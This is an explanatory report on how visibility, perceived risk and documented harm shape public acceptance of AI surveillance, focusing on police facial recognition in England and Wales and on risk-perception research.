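# Public acceptance of AI surveillance: visibility, perceived risk and actual harm

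## What acceptance, salience and harm mean here

AI surveillance is the use of pattern-recognising software to watch people, identify them or single them out for suspicion. Police forces compare faces in the street with photographs of wanted people, and roadside cameras read number plates. Security agencies sift communications, welfare offices score claimants for likely fraud, and AI companies scan what people type to chatbots. The public tolerates some of these systems and resists others. One explanation is that resistance depends on how noticeable a system is and little on how much harm it does. If so, and if governments regulate what voters complain about, a harmful system that nobody notices can run for years without restraint.

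Police use of live facial recognition in England and Wales is a small-scale example of the puzzle. A police van parks on a high street, and software compares every passing face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. If a face matches nothing, the system deletes the data at once. If it seems to match, an officer nearby decides whether to approach the person. According to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), police tell the public about deployments through signs at the site and posts on social media.

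In retrospective facial recognition, police try to identify someone from an existing image, such as a still from a shop's CCTV. Software compares the image with photographs that police took of people on arrest, and a trained operator checks the closest results by eye. The people in the database don't see the search happen. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) reports over 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, the shared store of custody photographs.

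In Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, complains that live facial recognition cameras have "dominated the public space surveillance debate", when he thinks the larger issue is what the state does with the images from everyone's cameras. The public is also more wary of live cameras. In a Home Office survey reported by the UK government, 97% of people thought retrospective searches were at least sometimes acceptable, against 88% for live cameras. That preference may be reasonable, since a retrospective search starts from a crime, while live cameras scan everyone who passes.

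Yet both systems have led police to the wrong man. In February 2024 live cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, with a photograph of his brother. The High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) describes how officers stopped and questioned Thompson, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The database search led police to Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that in January 2026 police handcuffed Choudhury at home in Southampton and held him for close to ten hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Two cases cannot show how often either system makes mistakes, but the more serious mistake came from the database search, which passers-by never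 see.

### Acceptance and acceptability

Acceptance is what people say or show they will tolerate. Surveys and votes measure it directly, while protest and avoidance are rougher signs of it. Acceptability is whether a system deserves to be tolerated, which depends on what it is for, whom it harms, whether a less intrusive method would work, and who is accountable for its mistakes. Majority support in a poll is not enough to make a system acceptable, but public opinion is still relevant because people who object to a system often know something about living under it that its designers do not.

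*Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems* shows the difference between public acceptance and ethical acceptability in another field, using three projects that turned wastewater into drinking water. It concludes that focusing on winning acceptance can hide ethical questions, and that even an ideal programme of public participation is not enough to make a project ethically acceptable.

The 97% approval of retrospective facial recognition dates from before December 2025, when the public learned that at some settings the algorithm behind the national database produced far more false matches for black and Asian faces than for white ones. Respondents therefore gave their view without knowing a serious reason to object. Conversely, a camera could be accurate, narrowly used and well supervised, and still draw protesters because it is visible.

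Lawfulness is separate from both. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy left officers too free to choose where and against whom to use live cameras. The High Court found the policy lawful and dismissed the claim in April 2026, but the judges stressed that they were not ruling on the technology's merits as a policing tool. The ruling does not establish that the cameras are justified or that Londoners want them.

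A lack of protest is harder to classify, because people can accept only what they have some idea of. Police had been running searches against passport photographs since at least 2020, but few people knew until Liberty Investigates' *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* brought the practice to light in January 2024. It would be a mistake to record the lack of protest before then as acceptance.

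### What can be salient

Salience is how strongly something draws attention. The word causes confusion in arguments about surveillance because the attention can be on three different things: the surveillance itself, as when a shopper notices the van; an abuse or mistake, as when newspapers report Choudhury's ten hours in custody; or the threat the system is meant to stop, such as a riot or a murder.

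Attention to the cameras tends to lower support because it reminds people of a burden they bear themselves. News of an abuse also lowers support, and it ties that burden to a particular person. Attention to the threat tends to raise support because it makes the benefit concrete. The effect of salience therefore depends on what is salient, so "salient surveillance is unpopular" is wrong as a general rule.

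Even for a single event, it is often hard to tell whether salience raises or lowers acceptance. Statewatch's *England* (2026) recounts that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised wider use of facial recognition after riots in England in the summer of 2024. That is evidence that the government acted on a salient threat, but only weak evidence that public opinion had changed. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers announced a new watchdog and reported 173 arrests from a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, including arrests of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The announcement draws attention to the cameras, the worries about them and the suspects all at once, and nobody could say in advance which would most affect readers' views.

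Visibility is whether the people subject to a system can perceive it operating. Awareness is how much people say they have heard or know about it, and the two vary separately. Someone who has read about the passport searches is aware of them but will never see one take place, and a commuter can walk past a sign about live cameras every week without reading it. Visibility is one source of salience, along with news reports, court cases, campaigns and friends' stories.

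Visibility also counts in a system's favour, which complicates any complaint that the public punishes what it can see. People can question, avoid or sue over a camera they know about. Ed Bridges challenged two deployments of live cameras by South Wales Police. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) quotes the lower court's finding that the deployments were proportionate, partly because the police had used the cameras openly and with public engagement. Some loss of support may be an unavoidable result of operating openly.

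### Actual harm

Actual harm is documented injury to people, such as a wrongful arrest, a debt the state had no right to claim, stalking by someone with access to camera records, or speech given up out of fear. Where the records allow, it can be measured by the number of cases and their severity. Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge a system to be, whatever the records show.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between tangible and intangible harm from AI in general. Tangible harm is observable, verifiable and definitive, while intangible harm cannot be directly observed or has no material or physical effect. CSET notes that tangible harm is easier to detect, so data on it are more consistent and easier to analyse. It also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, and "actual harm" here means only harm that has occurred.

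Some wrongs of surveillance go uncounted. One is the loss of anonymity. The Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations* (2026), guidance for staff who search passport and immigration photographs, warns that a search could affect the privacy of every person in the database, including those it does not match, so there is either no victim to list or tens of millions. Another is the chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful acts because they think they are watched. Carlo argued before the High Court that live cameras at demonstrations risk this effect, but no police force records who stays away. A good survey can document some of this harm, but the answers are people's accounts of their own conduct and cannot be added to a count of arrests.

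No common scale exists, and the attempts to build one show why. The simplest method is to count incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and classifies it by machine; the results are not the organisation's official views. Choudhury's arrest has one entry, *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrest in UK* (OECD, 2026). The passport searches also have one, *UK Police Secretly Use AI Facial Recognition on Passport and Immigration Databases* (OECD, 2025), which lists the general public as the affected group. Counting entries would treat the two as equal, so it doesn't help compare their harm.

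Grading each incident by severity only partly improves on this. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts incidents into 13 categories of harm with five levels each, from negligible to catastrophic. Its makers acknowledge that voluntary reporting skews the sample, and that a scale for single incidents misses diffuse harms that build up across many events. Critics of mass surveillance are mostly concerned with these diffuse harms.

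Another method is to multiply a small intrusion by the number of people who suffer it. Bridges's lawyers proposed something similar, asking the judges to weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned, as well as on Bridges. The Court of Appeal refused. It held that the effect on each passer-by was negligible and did not count for more because others shared it, since balancing was "not a question of simple multiplication". The judges said the answer might differ if someone challenged a general policy, and they found for Bridges on other grounds. The Home Office, however, tells its staff to weigh each search against the privacy of everyone in the database. The legal questions differ, but there is no agreed rule for adding small intrusions together.

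Even the size of a surveillance system depends on the unit used to measure it. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that in 2024 live cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces, while police ran 252,798 retrospective searches. Measured by faces scanned and searches run, the live system is about eighteen times larger. But the Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records. If each retrospective search checked all of them, the searches involved roughly four trillion comparisons, while live cameras using a watchlist of 10,000 people would have made 46 billion. Measured by comparisons, the retrospective system, which the public doesn't see, is about ninety times larger.

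Records of harm also depend partly on visibility. Thompson knew at once that cameras had picked him out, but a person whom police visit after a database search may never learn why they came, and so may never complain, sue or reach a journalist. Documented harm from a hidden system is therefore a minimum, and a lack of records may mean either that nobody was hurt or that nobody looked.

### The claim in three parts

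The idea that people react to what they notice, and not to what hurts them, runs together three statements that could be true or false separately:

- (a) Acceptance changes when a system becomes more noticeable, though its harm has not changed.
- (b) Across systems, acceptance does not follow the order of documented harm.
- (c) Public opinion is therefore a poor guide to where oversight is needed.

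Statement (a) would be false if people's opinions and behaviour did not change when they learned of a system. It would also be false if opinion changed only when the news included evidence of injury or rule-breaking, because people would then be responding to harm. Real disclosures seldom make clear whether people are responding to harm or to learning that the system exists. Privacy International's *Revealed* disclosed that searches of passport photographs had risen from 2 in 2020 to 417 in 2023, and criticised the lack of a public policy governing them. Campaigners threatened legal action and members of Parliament protested. The release did not coincide with any new injury, which fits (a), but the anger may have been about the secrecy or the missing rules, both of which are legitimate grounds for anger. A factorial survey experiment, which randomly varies features of a described system and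 measures the effect of each on opinion, can separate such causes more clearly than real events can.

If any change in support confirmed (a), it would be too easy to satisfy, so the direction matters. Attention to the surveillance or its abuses should lower support, and attention to the threat should raise it. A steady rise in support after people noticed the cameras, with no crime scare in the news, would count against (a).

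Statement (b) would fail if ranking the systems by harm and by public resistance gave the same order. Without a common scale of harm, only some pairs of systems can be ranked. One system clearly does more documented harm than another if it has injured more people at least as severely. If one has injured more people but the other has injured them more severely, the pair has no harm ranking to compare with public opinion. Five cases can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match between harm and resistance would be unlikely to arise by chance. A partial match would prove little either way. A mismatch would not show that the public is irrational, since people may reasonably accept a more harmful system that also does more good.

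Statement (c) depends mainly on (b) and on the value judgment that oversight belongs where harm, or the risk of it, is greatest. People who think oversight should respond to what citizens care about will reject that judgment, and theories of legitimacy disagree about it. Even if the judgment is accepted, (c) would be wrong if the public had regularly become alarmed about the harmful systems before auditors, judges or journalists identified them.

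The bias in the national database is a small piece of evidence that public concern can miss problems. Testing by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, established the bias, and public concern had not led anyone to it. The data protection regulator had also missed it. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator's deputy head said that her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. It is therefore fair to compare public opinion with the other ways of finding problems, which also miss some.

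### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to facial recognition, licence-plate cameras, disclosed state surveillance, welfare-fraud algorithms and the monitoring of chatbot conversations.

1. How visible is the system? The answer can differ within one case, as it does between the van and the database, and it concerns the people subject to the system, not the officials who run it.
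2. What harm is on record? Numbers and severity come first where they exist, then the wrongs that leave no count, with a note of who was in a position to record anything.
3. What do surveys show? A survey has to describe a system in order to ask about it, so its respondents know more at that moment than the public does. The wording of the description matters, and so does whether the question mentions a crime.
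4. What happened when visibility changed? This bears most directly on (a), and the evidence is usually the poorest. Surveys from before a disclosure are rare, because pollsters do not ask about systems they have never heard of. What remains is the reaction afterwards: lawsuits, cancelled contracts, new rules, people changing their habits, or nothing much.

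## How people judge risk, and where judgment parts from recorded harm

People's fears often do not match recorded harm, and psychologists first measured this mismatch for hazards that kill. In the late 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, of the research group Decision Research in Eugene, Oregon, began asking people to rate the risks of activities and technologies ranging from swimming to nuclear power. They could compare the ratings with annual deaths, a common scale of harm that surveillance lacks. Their approach, the psychometric paradigm, measures perceived risk with rating scales and then tries to explain it.

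### Risk ratings and deaths

In the first study (1978), 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rated 30 activities and technologies and thought most of the risks too high. A follow-up, *Rating the Risks* (1979), compared four groups: League members, students, members of a business and professional club, and 15 people who assessed risks for a living. Everyone rated the present risk of death from the same 30 items, giving the least risky item a 10 and scoring the others in proportion, so a rating of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

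The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' risk ratings had a correlation of .92 with those estimates, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was .62 for League members, .56 for the club and .50 for students. Squaring these figures shows that about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings was associated with estimated deaths, compared with 25% to 38% for the other groups.

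Ignorance of the death rates explains only part of this. In a related study, people saw 106 pairs of causes of death and picked the more common cause in each. League members were right 77% of the time and students 71%, against 50% for guessing. Nuclear power is the clearest sign that people judged risk by something besides the number of deaths. League members and students expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than any other item on the list, but still ranked it the riskiest.

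Part of the reason was fear of a disaster. Almost 40% of respondents thought nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people in an exceptionally bad year, and over a quarter thought it would kill 100,000 or more. A US government study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year.

The researchers also asked for ratings on nine qualities of each risk, including whether people take it on voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how soon the harm follows, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether it inspires dread. Lay people's risk ratings could be predicted almost perfectly (a multiple correlation of .95) from their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, their dread, and how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal. The experts' risk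 ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

Many of the nine scales moved together. Risks that people run voluntarily, for example, also tended to be ones they thought familiar and controllable. Factor analysis exploits such overlaps by replacing many scales with a few underlying dimensions. For two dimensions, the model for hazard *h* on scale *j* is roughly

rating(*h*, *j*) ≈ a(*j*) × F₁(*h*) + b(*j*) × F₂(*h*)

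where F₁ and F₂ are the hazard's positions on the two dimensions, and a and b measure how strongly the scale reflects each. Two dimensions were enough for all four groups. Slovic reviewed the larger studies that followed in *Perception of risk* (1987) and named the dimensions "dread" and "unknown". Hazards high on dread seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears them. Hazards high on unknown are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

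Dread was much more closely associated with perceived risk and the wish for strict regulation than the unknown dimension was. Being hard to observe belongs to the unknown dimension, so if surveillance followed the same pattern, visibility would matter less than whether people feel able to control a system and think it is fair.

### Availability

People ranked the causes of death roughly correctly, but their mistakes followed a pattern. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, attributed much of this pattern to the availability heuristic, a mental short cut in which people judge an event to be common if they can easily recall or imagine examples. The short cut often works, since common events usually leave more examples in memory, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable.

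In one experiment, researchers told people that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the toll from 40 other causes. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, which killed about 15 times as many. They judged homicide as deadly as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. The overestimated causes were dramatic, while the underestimated ones tended to kill one person at a time and to be common in non-fatal form. This pattern is more reliable than the absolute estimates, some of which changed by as much as a factor of five when the researchers gave another group the figure for electrocution (1,000 deaths) as a starting point.

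Newspapers had a similar bias. Barbara Combs and Slovic examined two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States and found about three times as many articles on homicide as on death from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People attributed more deaths to causes for which the newspapers reported more deaths, even after the researchers controlled for the true number (partial correlations of .89 and .85). These correlations don't show whether coverage shaped people's estimates, because editors also print what readers already care about.

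Passers-by can remember a surveillance van on a high street, and reporters can write about a person who was wrongfully arrested, but a score in a welfare office's computer gets neither kind of attention until somebody exposes it.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to hidden surveillance. Students saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated the share of failures due to each, including a final category for all other problems. Some students got a diagram with half the main branches missing. In one version, the share they gave to "other" should have risen from about 8% to 47% to account for the missing branches, but it only doubled. Experienced car mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gaps. People who think of cameras but not database searches when they consider how the state watches them may well underestimate what they have left out in the same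 way.

Slovic and colleagues also found that people needed only a branch's name to judge how much trouble it caused. So a poll may change how much people worry about a hidden system just by naming it.

### Feeling and probability

Availability affects people's estimates of how common a harm is. With the affect heuristic, people judge both how risky and how useful a thing is from their general liking or dislike of it. That would explain why, in many studies, people who think a technology is risky also think it has few benefits. Among the activities that a society keeps, one might instead expect the riskier ones to be more useful, because people tend to abandon things that are both dangerous and useless.

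The correlation could have other causes, so Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the mechanism directly in 2000. They gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology and checked whether people's judgment of the other changed. People told that the benefits were high tended to rate the risks lower. Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and again found the inverse relationship, although describing low benefits did not raise perceived risk. The 1978 League study had found little relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit, so the strength of the effect seems to vary with what people rate and how they rate it.

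The affect heuristic is a plausible reason why arrest figures could reassure people about facial recognition. The 173 arrests that the Home Office reported in Croydon are not enough to work out how often the cameras pick the wrong person, but a reader pleased by the arrests may still think mistakes are less likely.

When an outcome is vivid and frightening, people can also respond to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrated it in 2001 by asking people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. The median offer to avoid losing the money was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the median offers were $7 and $10.

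People can make the opposite mistake with familiar hazards and dismiss a small probability that adds up. Slovic and colleagues give the example of seat belts. About one in 3.5 million car trips in the United States ended in a death, which makes a belt look pointless. Across 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime's driving, the chance of being killed is about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered a single trip.

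The same arithmetic applies to cameras. If the chance of a false match is *p* on each pass, the chance of at least one in *n* passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera wrongly flagged one passer-by in 100,000, and that a commuter walked past it 450 times a year. The commuter's average risk of being wrongly flagged at least once would be under half a percent in a year and about 4% over ten years. But most commuters would face almost no risk, while someone like Shaun Thompson, whose brother's photograph was on the watchlist, would face far more than the average. A low average error rate can therefore correctly reassure most people but be a poor guide to the risk a few of them face.

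### Social amplification

Most people learn about a risk from others, and the message changes on the way. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Slovic and colleagues described this process in a framework called the social amplification of risk. News of an event such as an accident or a leak passes through journalists, officials, campaigners, scientists and friends, who each choose what to repeat and how to interpret it. The public then reacts to the altered account, and that reaction can lead to lawsuits, new rules, lost business or distrust of similar technologies. The process can make a risk seem smaller as well as larger.

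Public concern about genetic engineering grew in the 1970s after scientists working on recombinant DNA said publicly that newly created organisms might escape and cause harm. At first people praised their openness. Then, as Slovic and colleagues recount, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, the public forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and critics turned on the scientists who had raised them.

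A serious hazard can cause little public alarm. One example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses. Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, reports that in 1987 experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In polls from around the same time, the public was most worried about chemical waste and water pollution, and much less about indoor air. One likely reason is that radon in houses is usually natural, so reporters and campaigners had no polluter to investigate or sue.

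The framework is more useful for describing events afterwards than for predicting them. To say that the media amplified a risk, one needs to know how large it was beforehand, and for surveillance that is usually disputed. A strong reaction to one event may also be sensible. People who knew nothing about the national police database could reasonably infer from Alvi Choudhury's arrest that others had been wrongly identified too, particularly once they knew that the algorithm made more false matches for Asian faces. Whether that counts as amplification or learning depends on facts about the database that newspaper readers cannot check.

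### A van and a welfare score

The table compares the police van that scans faces, which is easy to see, with a welfare office's fraud score, which is invisible, on some of the scales behind the dread and unknown factors. The ratings are based on what such systems typically do and what each scale means, and survey respondents might rate them differently.

| Scale | Face-scanning van | Fraud score for welfare claimants |
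|---|---|---|
| Control (dread) | People who see the signs can take another street | Claimants can avoid it only by giving up the benefit |
| Severity (dread) | Usually a short stop, sometimes an arrest | Lost income, or a debt that the claimant may not owe |
| Many harmed at once (dread) | Officers stop people one at a time | One faulty rule can affect thousands |
| Fairness (dread) | Everyone who passes, though police choose the street | Only people who claim |
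| Observability (unknown) | A van, signs and officers | Nothing to see |
| Delay (unknown) | Minutes | Months or years |

The score is worse than the van on every row, so the psychometric paradigm, taken literally, predicts that the public will fear it more and want it regulated more strictly.

However, psychometric studies show volunteers a list of hazards, while members of the public can only worry about systems they have thought of. As a rough model, average concern equals the share of people who have thought about a system multiplied by how worried those people are. For example, if 80% have thought about the van and rate their worry at 4 out of 10, while 5% have thought about the welfare score and rate theirs at 7, average concern is 3.2 for the van and 0.35 for the welfare score. If a scandal then brings the welfare score to the attention of 70% of people, average concern about it rises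 to 4.9, higher than for the van, even though the welfare score itself has not changed. These figures are invented, but similar ones would give the same result.

Invisibility has no fixed effect on how people judge a hazard, even when they have heard of it. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* lists it among the things that make a fear worse, and fear of radiation from nuclear power is consistent with that. But radiation from medical X-rays is just as invisible, and Slovic and colleagues found that people often underestimate its risks. They attributed the difference to people associating nuclear power, but not X-rays, with nuclear weapons. Many people also never worried about radon, which is invisible too.

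Most people may never think about the welfare score. Those who learn about it may be horrified, or they may regard it as routine administration, much as patients regard an X-ray as routine medicine, especially if they never expect to claim welfare. So the psychometric work does not yield a single prediction about hidden surveillance, but it suggests that disclosure should cause the biggest change for systems that few people have thought about and that take control away from the people they affect.

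### Experts and the public on AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues applied the psychometric approach to AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them, chosen at random, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. *AI & Society* published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

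On average, the public saw more risk and less benefit in AI than the experts did, as lay people have with many other technologies. In judging AI's overall value, experts gave benefit about three times as much weight as risk, while the public gave it about twice as much. Perceived risk and benefit were also more strongly negatively correlated among the public (−.64) than among experts (−.30), which is consistent with the affect heuristic but does not prove it.

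The scenarios closest to surveillance do not follow the general pattern. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100, where a high risk score means "very risky" and a negative value score means "bad overall".

| What AI does in ten years | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervises our behaviour in public | 62 | 46 | −51 | −22 |
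| Supervises our private life | 65 | 67 | −67 | −51 |
| Knows everything about me | 74 | 61 | −63 | −47 |
| Prefers certain groups of people | 62 | 38 | −59 | −33 |
| Decides who gets an important loan | 29 | 42 | −17 | −33 |
| Average of all 71 scenarios | 19 | 35 | −4 | −20 |

The experts saw more risk than the public in AI that supervises people in public, and thought much worse of it overall. They were also more worried about AI that favours some groups over others. The public distinguished sharply between supervision in public and in private life, but the experts hardly did. Experts rated the value of AI that prevents crime at −3, compared with the public's +12.

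The loan scenario is the closest to a welfare score. The public rated it slightly less risky than supervision in public but worse overall. This is some evidence that people can object strongly to a score they don't see once someone describes it to them.

These comparisons are rough. About 25 experts rated each scenario, and their ratings varied so widely that an expert average could easily be off by 25 points. The 16-point gap in risk for supervision in public could be chance. The 29-point gap in value is harder to attribute to chance, and the experts gave the lower value rating in each of the first four rows of the table. The experts were a convenience sample, about two-thirds of them from Germany, and the scenarios were single phrases that didn't mention a police force, a purpose or a safeguard.

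American data give some support to the reversal. In Imagining the Digital Future's *comparing general public views with expert opinions*, 79% of technology experts expected AI to do more harm than good to privacy, compared with 66% of the public. The public worried more about jobs. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) summarises a Pew Research Center survey in which experts were far more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on jobs and medical care, but only slightly more optimistic about its effect on criminal justice.

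We therefore can't assume that the public exaggerates the dangers of AI surveillance while experts see them in proportion. Experts' ratings also can't stand in for actual harm. In 1979 the researchers could compare both groups' ratings with a count of deaths, but Brauner and colleagues had no such count, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how many people automated decisions have wrongly put in debt.

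### Objections to the psychometric paradigm

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the psychometric paradigm explains much less than it appears to, because its best-known results come from averages. If differences between hazards account for a fifth of the variation in individual ratings, and personal differences and noise account for the rest, then averaging over 40 people leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by 40. Differences between hazards then account for 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/40), or about 91%, of the variation in the averages. A model can therefore fit the averages almost perfectly but explain little of why some people are more frightened than others.

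Brauner and colleagues found that perceived risk and benefit explained 55% of the variation in how individual experts valued AI, and 82% of the variation among individual members of the public. When the researchers averaged the answers for each scenario and compared scenarios instead, the figures rose to 92% for experts and 96% for the public.

Averages hide differences in how people judge risk. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers about AI. The largest group, 43%, was worried but pragmatic, and another 29% were extremely alarmed. People who were more worried about AI also tended to think speeding and drunk driving were worse problems where they lived. This suggests that surveys of fear about a particular technology partly measure a general tendency to worry.

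Sjöberg's point is strongest against claims about individuals. The average is a sensible measure for comparing surveillance systems, because governments respond to the overall level of opposition. But five cases are far fewer than the 30 hazards in the 1979 study, and a general tendency to worry could raise opposition to all five without changing their order.

Explaining perceived risk by dread can also be circular. Saying that people think nuclear power is risky because they dread it is close to saying that they fear it because they fear it. Control, consent and fairness are better explanations because researchers can check whether a hazard has those features without asking whether anyone is afraid of it.

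Other critics object to treating the gap between ratings and deaths as a mistake. In a guide to disputes about risk, the US National Academies call the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risk misconceived and suggest that lay people and experts are solving different problems. An expert who measures risk by counting deaths has already decided that a death from a chosen risk matters as much as a death from an imposed one, and many thoughtful people disagree. Slovic and colleagues similarly denied that public fear of nuclear power was irrational. They pointed out that the facts were in dispute and that experts had been wrong before, for instance when doctors irradiated enlarged tonsils.

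Experts can also be wrong when they go beyond their data. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer, but none of the ranges did.

This defence of public judgment is right about values but does not extend to errors of fact. People make no mistake when they object more to a risk because nobody asked their permission, but those who think that homicide kills as many people as stroke are wrong, whatever they believe about consent or fairness.

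Consent and fairness are good reasons to object to a face-scanning van, and even better reasons to object to a fraud score. Benefit claimants cannot avoid the score the way pedestrians can avoid the van by taking another street, and the burden falls only on people who need the money. Someone who objects to the van on these grounds, but knows about the score and does not mind it, needs a further reason, such as a belief that the score catches more cheats.

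## Police facial recognition in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales use three forms of facial recognition, some much more visible than others to the person being scanned. Researchers have asked the same people about all three, so they can be compared more closely than systems in different countries.

### How the three forms work

In each form, software converts a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and scores its similarity to each template in a database. Police choose a threshold, and any score above it counts as a possible match. A lower threshold finds more of the people police are looking for, but also more people who merely resemble them. POST reports that some live systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Companies score similarity differently, so the same threshold can be strict in one system and lax in another.

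Besides live cameras and retrospective searches, police use operator-initiated facial recognition. An officer who has already approached someone photographs them with a phone, and an app compares the picture with a police database, mainly to identify people who cannot or will not give their names.

| Form | What the person scanned can see | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Live | A van or fixed cameras, with signs and officers | 13 of 43 forces by March 2026 |
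| Retrospective | Nothing | Every force |
| Operator-initiated | An officer pointing a phone | South Wales and Gwent, with a trial in London |

Live cameras are visible partly because police forces must tell the public when they use them, except in a critical and urgent threat. This has been required since the Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment in Ed Bridges's case. Operator-initiated scans, which officers make with a phone, are obvious to the person being scanned, but other people may not know that police do this. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, complained that she had to force the mayor to disclose a Metropolitan Police trial of about 100 devices.

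### The Home Office survey

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) has the most detailed comparison of opinion on the three forms. In January 2025 a Home Office contractor invited 9,676 adults, chosen at random from a panel recruited by address, and 3,920 gave usable answers online. Random selection makes the results more trustworthy than polls of volunteers, although the 60% who did not take part may have had different views. The contractor sampled extra people from ethnic minorities and South Wales, then weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error for the whole sample is about two percentage points.

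The Home Office, which promotes facial recognition, paid for the survey. Home Office researchers wrote the questions with the contractor after consulting police chiefs, the College of Policing and an ethics advisory group.

Overall, 64% of respondents supported police use of facial recognition, including 14% who supported it strongly. Another 11% opposed it, and a quarter had no clear view. Respondents then read a short description of each form and said how acceptable it was. The table shows these answers and how much respondents had heard about each form, in percentages.

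| Form | Heard a lot or a fair amount | Never heard of it | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | 26 | 9 | 36 | 45 | 16 | 1 |
| Live, to find vulnerable people | 14 | 28 | 31 | 35 | 26 | 5 |
| Live, to find suspects | 22 | 14 | 24 | 35 | 29 | 8 |
| Operator-initiated | 12 | 34 | 17 | 32 | 34 | 11 |

The headline approval figures are 97% for retrospective searches, 88% for live cameras looking for suspects and 84% for operator-initiated scans. Each figure adds together three grades of approval, but the scale has only one grade of disapproval. Someone who would allow live cameras only to catch a terrorist counts towards the 88%, as does someone who would allow them on every street.

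If only "always" and "usually" count as approval, 81% of respondents approve of retrospective searches, 59% of live cameras and about 50% of operator-initiated scans. The gap between the retrospective and live forms is then 22 points, compared with 9 in the headline figures. The headline figures therefore overstate acceptance of the two more visible forms and make people's views of the three forms look more alike than they are.

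Most of the 306 people who said live cameras were never acceptable for finding suspects made exceptions when shown a list of offences. In that group, 54% agreed that police could use them for murder, and only 30% still rejected them for every offence.

The descriptions may also have affected the answers. In the retrospective scenario, police are investigating a crime and have a picture of a suspect from the scene. In the live scenario, police scan people walking past a van and are not investigating a particular crime. So respondents compared a criminal investigation with a general search, as well as a hidden system with a visible one. None of the descriptions included how often the software picks the wrong person.

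### What respondents knew

Lack of awareness seems unlikely to explain why people tolerate retrospective searches, which are the hardest of the three forms to see in use but the best known. Operator-initiated scans are the least known and the least accepted. Familiarity may even increase acceptance, although people were more willing to accept live cameras for finding vulnerable people than for finding suspects, despite having heard less about that use.

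The ICO commissioned its own study from the research agency Revealing Reality, which ran focus groups and surveyed 3,216 UK adults in February 2025. Its findings suggest why a hidden system can seem familiar. Participants often said retrospective searches felt no different from what they assumed police already did with CCTV footage, and some had learned about the technology from television dramas. Many also assumed that police already compared suspects with passport photographs, which some found reassuring and others were resigned to.

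Much of the public's knowledge of police facial recognition was guesswork. In the ICO's survey, 95% thought police were using live facial recognition cameras in at least one of the places listed, and 49% thought police were using them in every one. Only a few forces had the cameras at the time.

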